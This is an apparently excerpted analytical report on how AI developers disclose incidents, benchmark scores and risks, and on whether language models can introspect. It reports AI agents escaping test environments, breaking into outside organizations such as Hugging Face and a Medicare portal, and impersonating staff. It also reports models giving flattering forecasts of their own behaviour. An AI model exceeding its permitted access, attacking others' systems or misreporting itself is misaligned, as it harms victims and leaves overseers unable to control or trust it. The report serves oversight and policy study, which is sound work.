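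OpenAI's slowest notice concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12 but did not email the agency that runs the portal until September 10. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

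| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Notice to those affected | First public report | First to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 (OpenAI's role: July 21) | Hugging Face |
| Claude breaks into three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27 (one still out of reach on July 30) | July 30 | Anthropic |
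| Meta's model breaks into one company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August 5 | The Information |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | Australian government |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July | July | September | The Wall Street Journal |

Further cases emerged through the autumn. Muncaster (2026) reported on September 10, in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, that Anthropic had found a fourth breach. OpenAI revealed that its agents had in May hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. In October, agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research institute Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI itself published the details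 in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

### Waiting for cover, or finding out late

Both of the earlier explanations for clustered disclosures could apply here. Developers may have known about their own incidents before July 21 and waited until OpenAI's bad news made it less damaging to come forward, or they may have found the incidents afterwards, when OpenAI's announcement led them to search their records.

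Most of the available dates suggest that developers disclosed these incidents when they did because they had only recently searched for them. Anthropic states that it began its review on July 23 in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It checked 141,006 test runs, saw signs of a problem the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It also says that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open internet connection until then. OpenAI similarly found the Medicare incident while reviewing earlier training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face.

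Google learned of its incidents from Irregular in late July. Irregular had just worked with Anthropic to review Claude's test runs, so it may well have looked for the same fault in tests it had run for other developers. If so, OpenAI's announcement led indirectly to Google's discovery, through a contractor that Google shared with Anthropic. No public statement confirms this, but it would explain why incidents from April and May both came to light in the last ten days of July.

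These discovery dates are also self-reported. A developer can use logs to prove when a model ran, but not when an employee first understood what it had done, and a developer that had known for months would have a reason to claim a later date. Google's date has somewhat better support. BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* reports that Irregular also says it told Google in July. But Irregular has a reputation to protect and would not want to admit that it had known since May.

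#### Signs that disclosure became cheaper

OpenAI's earlier incidents come closest to fitting the first explanation. Around May 26, one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over an internal server with administrator rights. OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker of the server software the next day, but the fuller story came out only after the attack on Hugging Face. By then, the earlier incidents were minor compared with what the public already knew.

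That sequence doesn't show that OpenAI chose to wait. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' communications, which would explain the silence as a failure to understand. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their review therefore could not establish what OpenAI's staff had understood in May and June.

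Anthropic could also present its news more favorably by disclosing after OpenAI. In its announcement, it pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open, and that its newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Readers who had feared another incident like the one at Hugging Face might have been relieved. The model by Acharya and colleagues predicts such relief after bad public news.

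Developers may also hope to share the blame, the motive that Tse and Tucker proposed for clustered earnings warnings. When California sued OpenAI in November, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the suit singled the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI was still the only developer named in the suit, and its defense in November is weak evidence of why any developer disclosed incidents in July.

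Google's timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rival's bad news prompts a developer to disclose its own. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to break-ins. Google already knew about Gemini's, which were arguably milder than Claude's, since Google says that Gemini stopped each time it realized it had entered a real system. In the model with public news, a developer with a relatively mild incident should disclose it once its rivals have disclosed theirs, but Google said nothing publicly until September.

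Google told the Journal that the incidents had caused no harm and so did not warrant public disclosure. It may have believed this, and it may also have judged that few people would infer anything from its silence. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were similarly too trusting of senders who reported nothing. Google says it did inform federal authorities and the affected companies.

#### When someone else knows

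The chance that somebody else will reveal an incident also matters, as it does in Marinovic and Varas's litigation model. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, it learned that Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet after that, so the single day it took to go public is little evidence of how it handles incidents that only it knows about.

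The Medicare case is more revealing, because the Australian government had not noticed the intrusion. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report it after finding it. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Checking facts takes time, but Anthropic, whose victims had not noticed anything either, notified them within three days of finding the incidents and published within six.

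The difference may reflect how candid each developer was, or just how many records each had to check. Information Age describes OpenAI's review as covering "billions" of runs. Anthropic also knew on July 30 that Irregular and at least two of the affected organizations could disclose what happened if it did not.

There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right. They involve only four large developers, and three of those had incidents in tests with the same contractor, so the cases are not independent. Both explanations could also be true of the same developer. OpenAI's news may have led Anthropic to search, and then made it easier for Anthropic to publish what it found.

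The public record is also a selected sample. A developer that reported no incidents may have searched and found none, or found some and hidden them. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger number doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. If the allegation is right, outsiders trying to explain the timing of disclosures had seen at most a third of OpenAI's cases.

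### Deadlines for reporting

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act now limit, or will soon limit, how long developers of the most capable models can wait before reporting a serious incident to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice supplements the EU's act with specific deadlines.

| Rule | What starts the clock | How long it runs | Who receives the report |
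|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer determines that such an incident has occurred | 72 hours | An office within New York's Department of Financial Services |
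| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident | "Without undue delay" under the act; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The rules might not have covered most of the break-ins of 2026. SB 53 mainly concerns incidents that injure or kill people or cause harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's agents met that description. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,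 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

The European code fits more closely, because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act regulates models that a developer places on the European market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

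If all three deadlines had applied to the Medicare incident, counting from August 12, the report would have been due on August 15 under New York's rule, August 17 under the European code and August 27 under California's rule. OpenAI's email came on September 10, two weeks after the last of these dates. The deadlines would have made no difference to OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which came one day after the company connected its agents with the attack.

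#### What a deadline does to waiting

A developer that hopes to disclose an incident while attention is on a rival's bad news has to wait for that news. If such news comes at random, once every 60 days on average, a developer that can wait six months has a 95% chance of seeing some in that time. The chance falls to 22% with a 15-day deadline, 8% with five days, and 5% with 72 hours. Short deadlines therefore remove most of the benefit of waiting. A developer may still use all the time it has, so a report on day 14 is only weak evidence that it was waiting for a rival's bad news.

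The deadline can be enforced only if someone can establish when the reporting period began. A dated log of alerts and staff responses can show this. Once the deadline has passed, a late report and the log together prove a violation, so the developer faces much the same now-or-never choice as the manager in Kremer and colleagues' model. Some developers may respond by concealing incidents permanently, which is riskier when a contractor or victim has separate records.

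### A clock that starts only on discovery

In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the intrusion. The incident first appears in OpenAI's internal records on August 12, 55 days after the intrusion. The Claude incidents went unnoticed for up to about three months. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't limit the time before discovery, and may lengthen it by giving developers a reason not to look for incidents.

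Suppose a developer must report any incident it finds in its logs, and thinks there is a 40% chance that they contain one. It would lose 10 by reporting an incident and 30 if outsiders discovered one it had missed. If outsiders would discover a missed incident one time in five, the developer loses 0.4 × 0.2 × 30 = 2.4 on average by not searching and 0.4 × 10 = 4 by searching. It therefore does better not to search, even if searching takes no time or money. Without the duty to report, it could search, fix the fault and keep quiet.

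Suppose a rival's disclosure prompts possible victims to check their own systems, so that outsiders would find half of all missed incidents. The loss from not looking is then 6, so the developer searches. This may be part of what happened in July, although the example leaves out the most respectable reason to search: to stop the next break-in.

Developers can also disagree with regulators about what counts as discovery. OpenAI's records offer several candidates:

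- Around May 26, one team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the internal server.
- On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

A 72-hour reporting deadline counted from July 5 would have expired on July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. But the July 5 finding concerned OpenAI's own systems, so a law aimed at serious harm to others might not have required a report. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

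New York's legislature tried to narrow this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025. That version also started the reporting period when a developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so a company could not gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. The period still would not start for an incident recorded only in logs that nobody had read. A rule could instead require developers to review their logs at fixed intervals, which would limit how late a discovery could be.

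The contractor Irregular knew about the Gemini incidents at least briefly before Google did. If the time a developer takes to disclose is counted only from when its own staff find out, a slow contractor gives it extra time. Contracts that require evaluators to report problems at once would reduce this extra time, but a developer has little reason to insist on them if learning late does it no harm.

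None of these deadlines determines when the public finds out. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries once a year. The agency that receives a report also makes its own decisions about when to disclose. Australia's government made the Medicare breach public two weeks after OpenAI's email arrived. Part of the delay was slow handling, since the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. But in the tabled messages, officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

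## What AI developers choose to report about their models

When a model breaks into another organization's systems, that organization may disclose the break-in before the model's developer does. But outsiders know much less than the developer about how capable or safe a new model is, so they rely mostly on what the developer publishes. Developers describe their models' abilities and risks in launch posts and in longer documents called *system cards*. They choose what to include, and outsiders can check some of it far more easily than the rest.

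OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, contains statements of four kinds:

| Kind of statement | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public test | 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions | Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test |
| Score on a private test | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games | The organization that owns the test can confirm the score |
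| Internal measurement | 4.2% on an internal test for false claims, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol | Very little without the test itself |
| Judgement of risk | Astra "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity" | Whether the published evidence supports the judgement |

Even a public score can mislead, because a model may have seen the answers during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers. The company built a second test from flaws of the previous three months and reported Astra's score of 39%, though it could have withheld it. OpenAI notes that some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so the drop doesn't show how much earlier exposure helped.

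### Publishing only the best version

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. This undisclosed policy mainly benefited Meta, Google and Amazon. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that should win a model about 64% of comparisons. The researchers also entered several private versions of their own and found that this could give an advantage even when the versions were identical.

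If the versions are identical, the whole gain is luck. But companies usually test versions that differ, so the winner may really be better. Suppose the standard deviation is 60 points for the versions' true quality and 25 points for measurement error. The best of ten then scores about 100 points above the average version, with 85 of those points due to quality and 15 to luck. A reader who knew how many versions a company had tested could subtract the part due to luck, as with the best of many tests, but the Arena's readers did not know that a correction was needed.

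Developers may also publish scores from a model that customers cannot use. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing results for Llama 4 from an internal build instead of the public one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Yann LeCun later said the company had fudged the results.

### Two scores on the same day

A developer can also choose between different ways of running the same model. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. The software around the model, called a *harness*, determines what it can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize, the foundation that owns the test, ran Astra with two harnesses, as reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes.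 The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI stressed the 99.9% figure and left the 62.7% figure out of its post. ARC Prize gave both at the top of its account, described the standard harness as the consistent way to compare developers, and said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence.

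OpenAI has a reasonable case for its settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, points out that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually discarded the oldest moves too. ChatGPT keeps the reasoning and summarizes long histories, so a score with those features is a better guide to how the product performs. A footnote to the launch post discloses that OpenAI used its own harness.

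The comparison with the earlier model is harder to defend. The launch post sets Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because its July post reported that the new settings had raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If they had raised its score on the private games by the same proportion, Sol would have scored about 22%. The table also gives 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but The Next Web notes that this model cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

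OpenAI reported Astra's highest score at any level of effort. Astra's six scores with the Provider Adapter average 98.3%, so picking the best added under two points, while the choice of harness added 37. A reader who corrected only for the choice of the best score would have missed nearly all of the combined effect of these two choices.

Unlike in the Arena case, an outside organization had the other result and published it the same day. Many people still repeated the misleading comparison. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. Readers in the laboratory also took selected evidence too much at face value.

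Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five scores changed after publication, including Astra's rate of false claims, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed when they revise one. The system card doesn't give the number of test items, as two Stanford researchers complained, so readers cannot judge whether a move from 4.2% to 2% is noise. With 100 items, a measured rate of 4.2% would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 10%. With 5,000 items, the range would be about 3.6% to 4.8%.

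### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. In September 2026, it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The figure uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Claude leads a task, at level AL4, if it can complete most of it from a general instruction under human supervision. In February, less than 1% of the work had reached that level.

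Anthropic compiled the figure from internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Outsiders know how the scale defines each level, but they cannot check the records to see whether Claude's ratings of its own work are too lenient.

They can be somewhat more confident about the increase than about the level. If the rating model wrongly credits Claude with leading a fixed share of all tasks, that share must be below 1%, or the February figure would have been higher. A constant error therefore cannot explain much of the 26%, but a growing error could, for example if staff began to describe their work in ways that gave Claude more credit.

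The figure also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the tasks Claude now leads once took 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the same work would get done 1.35 times as fast, all else equal. Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks, which could raise the speed further. But the gain could be smaller if people have to check everything it produces, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In its August risk report, the company estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

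It is hard to say which way Anthropic would want to bias the 26%. A high figure might impress investors, but it might also alarm regulators. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* recounts that chief executive Dario Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown five days earlier, and rapid automation supports his argument. An outsider therefore can't treat the figure as an admission against interest. The disclosure that Claude made the ratings is closer to one, since it gives readers a reason to doubt the result. But anyone would have asked who made them, so Anthropic gave up little by volunteering the answer.

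An earlier method, the survey, had different weaknesses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Using work records avoids asking people to estimate their own productivity, but raises the question of who rates the records.

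Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly. If it does, outsiders will know that it has a new figure each time one is due, and they will be much more suspicious of a missing figure than if the company had never started publishing them.

### What developers leave blank

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of an annual study, scores AI developers out of 100 on how transparent they are. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which its researchers interpret as a real deterioration. An average can also fall because the questions get harder or the study covers different companies, so the drop does not show that any particular developer became more secretive.

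Developers usually disclose the results of tests for abilities and risks. They disclose less about how they ran the tests, whether outsiders took part, whether others could reproduce the results, and how much of the test material was also in the training data. High *train-test overlap*, as this last measure is known, can inflate a score.

How strongly a missing figure suggests a high overlap between training and test data depends on how often developers withhold it for other reasons. Suppose half of developers have a high overlap, and 60% of all developers would withhold the figure regardless of its value to protect details of their training data. The rest publish it only if it is low. A developer that doesn't publish the figure then has a 63% chance of having a high overlap, compared with 50% for developers overall. If only 10% had an independent reason for secrecy, the chance would be 91%.

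Trade secrecy explains some omissions more plausibly than others. A model's internal design is valuable to competitors, and Anthropic withholds it even from the outside evaluators to whom it gives the most access, so readers can infer little about safety from silence about design. The number of items in a test is almost useless to a competitor, and the developer certainly knows the number, so omitting it is harder to excuse, although the developer may expect nobody to ask. The overlap between test and training data falls in between. A single percentage reveals little about the training data, but a developer might not have measured it, perhaps because it would rather not know.

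If readers assumed the worst about every unanswered question, large developers would gain by answering every question whose answer was harmless. They don't seem to feel this pressure, since the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle of the index. The index suggests that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. That would make sense if customers notice which company comes last but don't examine individual answers.

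### Documents that come after the model

If a developer describes a model's risks only after releasing it, people start using the model before outsiders can question the safety claims, however complete the report is. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model, as Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains. This prohibits late reports but doesn't guarantee time for scrutiny before release, because a developer can publish the report at launch.

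Outside reviews take longer still. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report as it stood on April 27, and the review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A careful review takes time, so the delay need not mean that anyone was stalling. But models change so quickly that a review of a finished report may describe the previous generation. Evaluators who start work during training can avoid some of this delay.

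### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such *embedded evaluators* could check the internal measurements and judgements that outsiders now have to take on trust.

Anthropic gave this access to six METR staff in October, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team, also of six, that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. The terms differ considerably:

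| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model design | Information it considers technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Public reporting | No veto for Anthropic over findings on risks, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | A right to explain the conditions and limits of the work |

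The right to describe limits is useful because, without it, readers could not tell why an evaluator's report does not mention a subject. The evaluator might have found nothing, not looked, or asked and been refused.

Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team can talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation should not have the final say on what investigators see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. That would be a serious gap if OpenAI published a figure like Anthropic's 26%, which drew on such records.

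OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and ask the company for a formal statement about something they have learned informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the program falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

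Another objection is that there are too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

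A small team of evaluators can find widespread problems if it chooses which records to read. Evaluators who read a random 5% of a company's records have a 79% chance of finding a problem that appears in 30 of the company's records, and a 5% chance of finding one that appears in a single record. These odds don't apply if the company selects the records, so restrictions on access may matter more than the number of evaluators.

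Evaluators' independence also depends on money and on what employees dare to tell them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly to evaluate Anthropic, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Evaluators without these ties may still soften their findings if they want the company to invite them back.

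In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who share their suspicion will probably say less to evaluators, who could then mistake the silence for a lack of problems.

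### Audits required by law

Embedded evaluators work inside a company at its invitation, but from 2028 Illinois will require developers that make the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire independent auditors every year. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, these auditors will check whether a developer follows its published safety framework. State officials will get the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary.

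Such audits can show whether a developer kept its promises, but not whether its models are safe. They may also encourage vague promises, because it is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to test every model for 30 days than a promise to do "appropriate" testing. The law limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to cover certain subjects, including how the developer sets risk thresholds and uses outside evaluators.

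The industry coalition TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply addresses who would do the audits better than what standard they would apply. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, calls the audits an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers, but the revenue threshold exempts nearly all such companies.

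A separate part of the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and it takes effect a year earlier, in January 2027. Each violation of the law can carry a penalty of up to $3 million, so lying will no longer be free, but that is less than 1% of annual revenue for even the smallest developer that must hire auditors. The ban would probably not cover a comparison like the one between 99.9% and 7.8%, because both numbers are accurate and neither is about catastrophic risk.

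## Whether language models know what they say about themselves

An outsider who doubts a developer's account of a model can also ask the model whether it would lie, give in to pressure or misuse a tool. Language models readily answer such questions, but their answers can be misleading even without any intent to deceive, because a model may lack access to the property it is describing.

In Dye's theory, a seller who knows nothing stays silent, but a language model that knows nothing about itself usually answers anyway, as fluently as a model that does know. If every model sincerely says it would stand by a correct answer when a user objects, whether or not it would, an observer can't tell from this which models would, just as a buyer can't tell which products are good when every seller calls hers good.

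### Three routes to a correct answer

A model can describe itself correctly without self-knowledge. It may have read that AI assistants tend to agree with their users and assume that it does too. It may also draw conclusions from text it has just written. *Introspection* means giving an accurate report that draws on the internal state it describes. Philosophers say that people have *privileged access* to their own minds, because a hungry person can feel his hunger, while others have to infer it from what he says or does.

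A language model's inference from its own text can easily be mistaken for introspection. A model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But in a later test described in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), researchers told the model to write a "crazy" sentence, and it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, a guess anyone could have made from reading the sentence.

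Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a language model knows what it says about itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts a stricter standard, under which changing the internal state must also change the report. For example, a developer might train a model both to act cautiously and to call itself cautious. The self-description would be true, but it might stay the same if the model later stopped being cautious.

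### Early positive results

Binder and colleagues (2024) *fine-tuned* a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behavior. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated preferences, and the models could then report those preferences. Lindsey (2025) added patterns to Claude's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. When he inserted a pattern that stood for writing in capitals, for example, the model could sometimes identify what the pattern stood for.

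These results are weaker evidence of an inner monitor than they might appear. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) point out that a model can predict its own answer by computing the answer it would give. This gives it an advantage over other models in predicting that answer, but does not require it to observe its own internal processes.

### Self-descriptions that fit other models too

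Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested more broadly whether models can predict their own behavior. They ran nine evaluations on 12 model versions from six developers. In one, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when challenged in each academic subject, then asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates.

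The table shows how well three sets of answers predicted a model's behavior:

| What the models saw | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about capable AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking about "you" did not. The last column has an unfair advantage, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their errors. Comparing each model's answers with one model's behavior at a time avoids this. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior.

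The answers were stable, so random variation does not explain the poor predictions. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted for every subject that it would never give up a correct answer. An observer who checked only for consistency would have found no problem.

A model's poor prediction of its own behavior matters only if that behavior is specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that models differ little in which academic subjects are hard for them. Only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to one model, compared with up to 97% in tests of whether agents follow company policy. Models also predicted their own behavior poorly in the policy tests, but they saw only the start of a long interaction and had to guess the rest.

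Naming the model in the question clearly made its forecast more flattering. When a high rate would be harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact questions. Someone who wants a forecast can therefore get a less flattering but equally accurate one by not naming the model.

A model shown its own record did not display any special insight into itself either. Its predictions reached 0.19, while those of another model that read the same record reached 0.28. Large frontier models described themselves no better than small ones did when given a description of the situation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. Fine-tuning on the record improved some predictions but also changed the model's behavior, so the predictions partly described how it had behaved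 before.

### Changes inside the network

Predicting behavior across many situations is hard. Lindsey's method is an easier test because the model only has to detect something happening inside it at that moment.

Singh and colleagues first examined a related method, in which researchers sort a model's internal states into categories and ask the model to predict the category. In one such experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The model then has to predict how strongly each of the two competing beliefs registers inside it. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the network's initial codes for two of the names involved, before the network had processed them. It still did as well as the model or better:

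| Accuracy in predicting the category | Llama 3-70B | Gemma 3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact: the model | 46% | 48% |
| Known fact: best classifier | 50% | 57% |
| Contradicting claim: the model | 54% | 42% |
| Contradicting claim: best classifier | 57% | 50% |

The classifier's success does not prove that the model used the same shortcut. But when Singh and colleagues removed such clues in another experiment by assigning the labels at random, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. This is a harsh test, because a model might have access to meaningful states but not to an arbitrary mixture of them, just as a person can report hunger but not a random combination of bodily signals.

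They then repeated Lindsey's experiment with an extra condition, in which they left the activations unaltered and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had detected real insertions with few false alarms, but in this condition they often reported an inserted thought. Even when Llama could choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and no manipulation, it did little better than chance. These models seem to detect that something is odd without identifying whether it came from the prompt.

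Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found even less evidence of self-knowledge. He altered the internal computations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. The main measure was the probability of ranking a randomly chosen altered run above an unaltered one. It was about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models. Guessing would give 0.5.

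Yet a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of the first model, Qwen2.5-7B, to report such changes, and the copy correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. The original answered "no change" every time, but it stated lower confidence when there had been a change.

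Some of Ferrara's models often gave answers he could not score, and artificial damage may be harder to describe than a state the model enters on its own. But *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an artificially induced pain state, which changed a model's behavior without the model mentioning it. The model could learn to name the state without error.

### Asking for a number

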